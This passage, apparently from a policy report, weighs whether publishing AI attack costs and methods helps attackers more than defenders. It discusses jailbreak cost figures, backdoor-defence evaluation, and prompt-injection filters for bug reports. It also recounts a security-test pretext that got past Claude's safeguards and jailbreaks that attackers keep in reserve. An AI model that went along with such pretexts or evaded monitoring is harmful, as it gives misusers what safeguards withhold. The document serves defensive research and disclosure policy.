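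Attackers can do some of their preparation where the victim can't see it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) shows that a model's ordinary answers can reveal a secret number that it has correctly refused to disclose. The attacker first has to learn how the particular model behaves, for which the experiments used 10,000 responses per prompt. The attacker can do this before choosing a victim, then reuse the result against others who rely on the same model. Only the company that runs the model can notice these queries, so a detection rate measured on the victim's own system doesn't cover the most conspicuous part of the attack.

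Nearly all these figures leave out labour. One hour at $30 would add 59 cents to each of the 51 bug reports, about 2,000 times their published cost. The same hour would add far less per report for someone who sends a million, so the most useful figure is the number of hours, stated separately from the price of each attempt.

### What to compare a defended system with

The accuracy loss reported for a defence can be misleading too. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) studied defences that remove backdoors from image classifiers. Researchers usually poison a model, apply the defence and report how much accuracy the model loses. Xu and colleagues also applied the defence to a second copy of each model, trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few for the backdoor to work. The second copy's accuracy loss serves as a baseline, like the tare, the weight of an empty container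 that a shopkeeper subtracts to find the weight of the goods.

On one standard attack, seven of the eight defences tested reduced the accuracy of clean copies of the model by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points. The eighth ruined most of the clean copies it treated. A developer who applies a defence as a precaution will usually be treating a clean model, so the accuracy lost on clean models matters more than the loss researchers normally report.

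Defences can rank differently depending on whether the loss is measured on poisoned or clean models. On the poisoned models, the loss was 1.39 points with a defence called SAU and 2.10 with one called NAD. On the clean copies, it was 2.70 points with SAU and only 0.33 with NAD. If a model has probability q of containing a backdoor, the expected loss is q times the loss on a poisoned model plus (1 − q) times the loss on a clean one. With one model in ten poisoned, the expected loss is about 2.6 points for SAU and 0.5 for NAD.

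The usual comparison can even make a defence seem to improve a model. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, the standard settings never reduce the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. This leaves the models less accurate than they could be. A defence that retrains such a model recovers some of that accuracy for reasons unrelated to the attack, and the benchmark records a gain. When Xu and colleagues changed only that setting for one attack, the average effect of three defences on the accuracy of clean copies of the model went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Of the 48 defence papers they read in full, two had relied on such gains to claim that their defence did not reduce accuracy.

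These experiments used fairly small image classifiers, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to language models, but the method does. The MetaPI study, for example, measured how well each defended agent did its ordinary work when not under attack.

### What to report

A publication that gives an attack's cost should include the following information, or say which parts are missing.

- Name the exact version of the target and the dates of the tests. Fairoze and colleagues collected data on eight commercial models in April 2026, but xAI retired the two Grok models on 15 May, so the later experiments had to leave them out. Without the version and date, a reader might take an old figure for a current one.

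- Describe the attacker's access and knowledge. In the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues, text computed from a small open-weight model's internals beat that model on 99% of requests, but it worked on only 15% when they tried it on a different, larger model. The attacker in the secret-number study has to know how many digits the number has. Defenders can sometimes remove an advantage like this more cheaply than they can fix the model.

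- Define success by the harm done where possible. In one agent system that Wang, Li and colleagues tested, the attack changed a decision in 59% of tasks but led to a real violation in only 24%, partly because a second model often refused to carry out the changed decision. A violation therefore cost about two and a half times as much as a changed decision.

- Give the full cost and its uncertainty. The report should list preparation, the price of each attempt, hours of work and the number of successes separately, with token counts and the date of the prices. It should count failed attempts and say how often the researchers repeated the experiment. Hou and colleagues ran each test once and advise readers to treat their narrowest leads over other methods as ties.

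- Measure detection on the same attacks as the cost, and false positives with the same filter settings. GPT-4.1-mini shows how misleading a detection rate can be without a false-positive rate. Authors should also state how many attacks both succeeded and escaped detection. Readers can then use that share in place of p(1 − d) and don't have to assume that detection and success are independent.

- Report what happened when the attacker adapted, including how many revisions the attacker made and what the attacker knew about the defence. Przymus and colleagues expect attackers to reword reports that a filter catches, but they did not test this, so 47% is probably the best that their filter would do against a persistent opponent.

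- Give the cost of each mitigation and the risk that remains. In the bug-report study, the best filter together with a review by GitHub's Copilot assistant flagged 35 of the 51 attacks, leaving 16 that passed both. Even the 35 depends on a person reading Copilot's comments, because Copilot showed only one of its security warnings with high confidence. The cost should include reviewers' time and any loss of usefulness when nobody is attacking.

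- Say who received a warning, when, and what they did about it. Przymus and colleagues notified GitHub and other affected parties. With the dates, a reader can work out whether the researchers measured the attack cost before or after any fix.

- State what the authors withheld and why. Przymus and colleagues released their scripts, prompts and malicious reports, so a new attacker could skip most of the preparation. Readers need to know what is public before they can decide which attack cost applies.

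## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Attackers and defenders read the same publications, but they start with different knowledge and can do different things with what they learn. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to compare how much publication helps each side. It argues that AI researchers had been too quick to adopt the customs of software security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more.

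Shevlane and Dafoe ask two main questions about attackers: whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they have the skill and money to use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a finding but couldn't have made it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Software does well on the last two because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and deliver it through automatic updates. Locks do badly on both. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master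 keys, and that change had to be made separately in each building.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. This argument applies better to phishing than to attacks on agents, which barely existed in 2020. A company can limit what its agent may spend or delete much more easily than change how its staff answer the phone.

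They also reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, and say a researcher should instead ask what the whole field should do. Otherwise five teams could each publish, expecting the other four to. But a researcher who holds back alone doesn't get the benefit of a field-wide rule. When Google withheld its quantum circuits, they stayed secret for only two months.

### One price, with and without the method

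Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on what researchers publish. On its own, MetaPI's figure of about 35 cents per attack helps only a narrow group of attackers. A beginner can't build an attack toolkit from a cost figure, and a professional can estimate the cost from a model's price list. The figure helps a competent programmer who could have built a toolkit but assumed it would be too expensive to run. It also helps defenders, because a manager who sees it can limit an agent's permissions without knowing how the attacks work.

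Publishing the attack method lets more attackers use the finding, but it also lets defenders' engineers test their own agents, which they can't do if they know only the attack's price. Releasing code mostly helps less skilled attackers and defenders because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, capable readers can often rebuild it from the paper.

A simple model makes the difference between a price and a tool clearer. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, assume that attackers weigh their expected gains against a fixed cost of getting a working attack and a smaller cost for each attempt. In slightly simplified form, an attacker who can make K attempts goes ahead if

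K × (g × v × (1 − u) − c) > F

where g is the gain from a success, v is the share of targets with the flaw, u is the share of those whose owners have fixed it, c is the cost of an attempt and F is the cost of preparation.

Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at ten cents each, half the targets have the flaw and each success is worth $1. With no fixes in place, the attacker earns $400 after paying for the attempts. An attacker who believes that preparation costs $1,000 won't bother. If a study then reports that preparation costs only $300, the attack looks worthwhile until owners have fixed 20% of the vulnerable systems. If researchers release a free tool that removes the $300 cost, the attack stays profitable until owners have fixed 80%.

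So publishing a price changes what attackers believe about F, while releasing a tool changes F itself. A published price can therefore discourage an attack if attackers had expected to spend less. A list of prices can also redirect attackers. FAR.AI's estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may help a buyer choose the safer model, but an attacker can also use them to decide which model to try first.

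### How much an attacker learns from each attempt

The legal scholar Peter Swire examined the broader question of when secrecy protects anything. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a post to a mailing list for advocates of full disclosure, he contrasted the computer experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the military one that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he tried to explain how both could be right.

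Part of Swire's explanation is that outsiders can improve some defences but not others. Programmers who read about a flaw in open-source software may repair it, whereas an army that published a map of its minefields would get little useful advice. The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical", since Swire rates each factor high or low instead of giving it a number. The factors include how much an attacker learns from each attack, how many attacks there are, whether attackers share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence afterwards.

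Most of these factors are reasons not to rely on secrecy to protect a public chatbot. Anyone can try thousands of prompts, see immediately which ones fail and post the successful ones online. Only the last factor varies much, because a company can change the defences on its own servers but not those of an open-weight model.

Secrecy protects some AI defences much better than others. An attacker learns immediately when a filter refuses a request, but learns very little from a monitoring system that records the request and leads to a ban two weeks later, because they can't tell which request caused the ban. Shostack + Friends Blog notes that Swire gives surveillance as a case where secrecy helps a great deal. Publishing exactly what a silent monitor looks for could therefore do more harm than publishing how a visible filter works. This is a problem for paired reports. Defenders can judge from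 an overall detection rate whether a monitor is worth having, but a breakdown by type of attack also shows attackers where the gaps are.

Aitel (2004), who ran the security company Immunity, told Swire not to publish the paper. He objected to the claim that computer security has no necessary difference from physical security, and asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" A hack is harder to notice than the theft of a chair. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same doubt about compromise recording. This is a good reason to add the chance that the victim notices to the model, but it doesn't show that the existing factors are wrong. Defenders have less chance to learn from attacks that victims don't notice, so they may depend more on what researchers publish.

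### Attacks on published software flaws

Most of the data comes from software security. Arora and colleagues used honeypots, which are computers set up only to attract attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact one, so researchers can easily tell attacks from normal traffic. The team had records from 14 honeypots for nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 known flaws at random from a public database and used published attack signatures to count the attempts to exploit each one.

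They classed each flaw in each period as secret, published without a patch, or patched. The table combines several of their counts.

| Status of the flaw | Observations | With at least one attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 214 | 37 | 17% |
| Published, no patch | 713 | 59 | 8% |
| Patched | 2,025 | 57 | 3% |

If the signatures identified the attacks correctly, attackers were using many of these flaws before anyone published them, as Hobbs said of burglars and locks. But the shares don't show that publication reduces attacks, because the flaws in the three rows differ in age and kind, and attackers may prefer new ones.

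Arora and colleagues tried to correct for such differences in three ways. The first, which compares how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next, suggests that publishing a flaw adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day and that patching a published flaw removes 0.48. Both results seem to depend on a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, the average for published flaws without a patch fell from 2.24 attacks a day to 0.28, but the calculation uses a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publishing adds about 0.25 attacks a day and patching makes almost no difference.

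The second method compares attacks on each flaw before and after its status changes. By this estimate, publishing a flaw adds 0.11 attacks a day, and releasing a patch for a published flaw adds another 0.17. The third method accounts for the time since publication and since the patch, and suggests that a patch prevents about 31 attacks per computer per day. That is hard to believe because the average unpatched published flaw attracted fewer than one attack every two days.

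All three methods suggest that publication leads to more attacks, but they give conflicting results on patches. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few heavily attacked flaws could easily change the results. The honeypots also recorded attempts rather than losses, and would have missed a skilled attacker targeting a particular company.

Arora and colleagues also report a simpler finding that is probably more useful to someone planning a release. The first attack came after 40 days on average when a flaw was published without a patch, but after only 16 when the patch came out at the same time. They think attackers learn from the patch itself. An embargo that ends with a patch therefore still gives attackers information, and users who are slow to install the patch lose much of the protection.

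### Faster attacks on more targets

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack on any given day after the report.

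The total number of attacks didn't change, according to a seminar summary from Temple University. Attackers used the flaw more intensively at first and then gave it up sooner. Whether this harms defenders depends on how soon they fix the flaw. Suppose a flaw attracts 1,000 attacks, either ten a day for 100 days or 20 a day for 50 days, and every user installs a fix on day 30. At ten a day, 300 attacks arrive before the fix, and at 20 a day, 600 do. If the fix takes 100 days, all 1,000 arrive before it at both rates.

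Mitra and Ransbotham could compare only the disclosures that researchers had chosen to make. Someone who publishes every detail may find different kinds of flaws from someone who goes through a coordinator, or may be dealing with a vendor who has ignored earlier reports. Statistical adjustments can reduce the resulting bias, but only for differences recorded in the data.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of the security company Symantec found a larger effect in *Before We Knew It* (2012). They searched records from 11 million computers for files that exploited a flaw before its public disclosure. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been exploited before disclosure. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

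Both sides can cite these numbers. Some attackers had been using the flaws for most of a year while the victims knew nothing, which is a strong argument for disclosure. But those attackers seem to have chosen few targets, and disclosure brought in many other attackers. The study had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so it can't show how much attacks would have grown without disclosure. The effects of disclosure and patching are also hard to separate. In Arora and colleagues' sample, about 160 of the 328 flaws became public on the day the patch came out.

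A 2018 case comes closer to separating the effect of publishing an exploit method from that of releasing a patch. Drupal, a program for running websites, released a patch for a serious flaw on 28 March. Details of how to exploit the flaw appeared on 12 April, and SecurityWeek reports that attempts surged in April and May. The patch had already been public for two weeks, so publishing the method probably caused the surge. Attackers' interest faded quickly, mainly because so many sites had installed the patch. This is only one case, and it may not be typical because the security press favors dramatic ones.

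### Faster repairs

Disclosure also speeds up patching. In the 2010 journal version of their study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Telang and Wattal found in 2005 that a vendor's share price tends to fall when a flaw becomes public, which gives the vendor a financial reason to hurry.

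These results are consistent with the evidence that attacks increase, because disclosure can speed up both patching and attacks. The outcome depends on how many attacks reach systems that still have the flaw. Suppose that without publication, a vendor takes 180 days to write a patch, customers take another 30 to install it, and one attack arrives each day, for a total of 210 attacks on unpatched systems. Suppose also that publication brings the patch forward to day 30 but raises the rate to five attacks a day. If customers still take 30 days to install the patch, 300 attacks reach unpatched systems. If they install it in five days, 175 do, compared with 185 without publication.

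In this invented example, the researcher and the vendor behave the same way each time, and whether publication helps depends on the customers' delay. Measurements of attack volume or patch speed alone can't show whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Eric Rescorla, whom Arora and colleagues cite, found in 2003 that many users hadn't protected themselves weeks after hearing of a flaw. Automatic updates have since shortened that delay for much software.

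Companies that run their own AI models have almost no such delay, but for open-weight models the delay may never end. Publishing the same jailbreak could therefore help defenders of a company-run model, if the company decides to act, and attackers of an open-weight model.

Rescorla also objected more generally in 2004 that if a program has so many flaws that fixing one makes no noticeable difference to its quality, publishing a flaw leads to attacks without making users safer. This seems a greater worry for jailbreaks than for ordinary software, unless one report lets the developer block a whole family of them.

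### What offenders have used against AI models

There is much less evidence about AI misuse, because usually only the developer can see what people ask its model. In January 2025 Google's threat-intelligence group reported that some people misusing Gemini had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts with minor changes, and that these attempts had failed. So at least some attackers use what others publish. The reported failures offer limited reassurance, because Google could report only the attempts it noticed and was describing its own product.

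Offenders also learn from each other. In February 2025 Microsoft named members of a group that had broken into customers' AI accounts, altered the services and resold access with instructions for producing forbidden images. Buyers of such a package don't have to read any research, though it could still reach them through sellers who do.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a few of them. The hackers had passed the attacks off as legitimate security tests. The following April, the security company LayerX announced that a similar pretext got past Claude's safeguards. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review, reports that LayerX had told Anthropic weeks earlier and that the loophole was still open.

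LayerX's announcement can't have caused an attack that came months before it. The announcement also hadn't led to a fix by the time of the article. Anthropic had a reason to leave the loophole open, since closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks. On these facts, publication had neither the harm critics expect nor the benefit supporters expect, although it could still have led to later attacks by people who read about the weakness in the news.

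The clearest sign that published tools help attackers is that free software can now strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, an AI security company that sells protection against such threats, told the Times that this was very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone". Even if he is right about how easy it has become, that doesn't show how many people have used the altered models to do harm.

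Google's report supports the claim that an offender used a published technique, but not that the offender succeeded because of it or could not have succeeded without it. To establish the last claim, an investigator would need to know what the offender would have done instead, which a log of prompts rarely shows.

### Jailbreaks held in reserve

AI companies may not observe the best jailbreaks. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people who find a new jailbreak keep it private so that they can use it before AI companies block it. A 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that waiting to use a jailbreak can be rational because it becomes more valuable as models become more capable.

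The essay includes a toy model. A jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so its chance of still working halves every h months. The value of using it grows by one unit each time the models' abilities double, which the essay puts at every 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, then waiting w months has an expected value of

(1 + w/4.3) × 2^(−w/h)

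Setting the derivative to zero gives a best wait of about 1.44h − 4.3 months, or no wait if that is negative. The table applies the formula to four half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value, compared with 1 today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 7.8 |

The five-year row roughly matches the median time that secret software flaws last before someone finds and discloses them, according to research cited in the essay. The argument depends on the comparable figure for jailbreaks, which nobody has published. If the half-life is under three months, an attacker should never wait. At six months, waiting adds only about 20%, which may not be worth it to a criminal who needs money now. The model also has the attacker use a jailbreak only once, although a careful attacker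 might use it quietly for months.

The essay presents no observed cases of attackers saving jailbreaks for better models. But if it is right that they do, developers who judge their safeguards by the attacks they see are overestimating how well those safeguards work. Published tests would then be more valuable, because researchers have no reason to hold back a good jailbreak.

The model also implies, though the essay doesn't discuss it, that publishing an attack's cost can prompt attackers to use jailbreaks they already have. Suppose a researcher announces that a type of jailbreak is cheap to find. Attackers who already have one can expect developers to start looking for it, so they cut their estimate of its half-life from 12 months to three. Their best plan changes from waiting about a year to using it immediately. Attacks would then rise after the announcement even though nobody had learned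 a new technique. The same effect could explain some of the increases in attacks that followed software disclosures.

### Whether a published price has changed anything

Nearly all of this evidence concerns flaws and methods. The best evidence on prices comes from defenders: NIST's response to EFF's DES machine, and Symbolic Software's advice to clients after Google's estimate. Both organizations were already moving toward these steps, so the price probably affected the timing more than the decision.

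There seems to be no documented case of an attacker acting because of a published cost figure, but such cases could go undocumented because criminals seldom explain how they chose a target. Investigators could search criminal forums and seized messages for cost figures from published studies. If a seller quoted one to attract customers, that would be good evidence that the figure had reached attackers, though not that it had caused an attack.

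The press has reported the price of AI jailbreaks. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 getting harmful answers from six AI models. Their misinformation prompts worked every time on models from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time on models from Google and OpenAI. The Spokesman-Review repeated the $50 figure in 2026. The article doesn't link the figure to any repair or attack. It also omits the number of successes, so readers can't calculate the cost per success.

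### A study that could measure the effect

To measure the effect of publishing an attack's cost, researchers would need to compare similar flaws that differ only in whether the cost was published. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could arrange this. When a developer confirms a flaw, the coordinator would publish a short notice that it exists, as Project Zero already does. For a randomly chosen half of the flaws, the notice would include the attack cost. For the other half, the coordinator would add the cost 60 days later. Any other differences between the two groups would then be due to chance.

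The study would measure how long developers take to repair each flaw, and how many attack attempts they detect before and after each notice. A developer's filter usually catches more attempts once its engineers know what to look for, so attacks would appear to increase. To avoid this, developers could keep their logs and later search the whole period's records with the same detector. Researchers could also set up decoy agents with no real customers, as Arora and colleagues did with honeypots, to count attempts without relying on the developers.

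The study would have to be large, because only 13% of the flaws in Arora and colleagues' sample were attacked. If publishing a price doubled that share to 26%, researchers would need about 145 flaws per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If it raised the share only to 20%, they would need about 440 per group. Project Zero has reported roughly 185 flaws a year under its deadlines, so an organisation handling that many would need about a year and a half for the smaller study and almost five years for the larger one. Measuring repair times would give an answer sooner, because every repaired flaw would provide a data point.

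Even a large study would miss some effects. An attacker who reads that one jailbreak is cheap may try another from the group without prices. Attacks would then rise in both groups, and the comparison would understate the effect of publishing prices. The coordinator could reduce this problem by publishing prices for every flaw in some months and none in others, though the study would then take longer. Researchers could check whether each attack resembles techniques logged before the notice, to separate attackers who learned something new from those who rushed to use what they already had.

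Someone else can also publish ahead of schedule. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it was worried about misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. A study of prices would have to record such leaks and analyse each flaw in its original group, because otherwise the secret group would be left with the flaws that nobody else found interesting.

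It would also be unethical for a coordinator to decide by lottery when to publish the cost of a jailbreak that gives reliable help with a biological weapon. The study could include only low-severity flaws, or flaws that the developer has already fixed but that may still be exploitable elsewhere. Its results would then apply mainly to ordinary fraud and hacking, where attackers are numerous and care about costs, and much less to a small group that wants to cause a catastrophe and might spend almost any amount.
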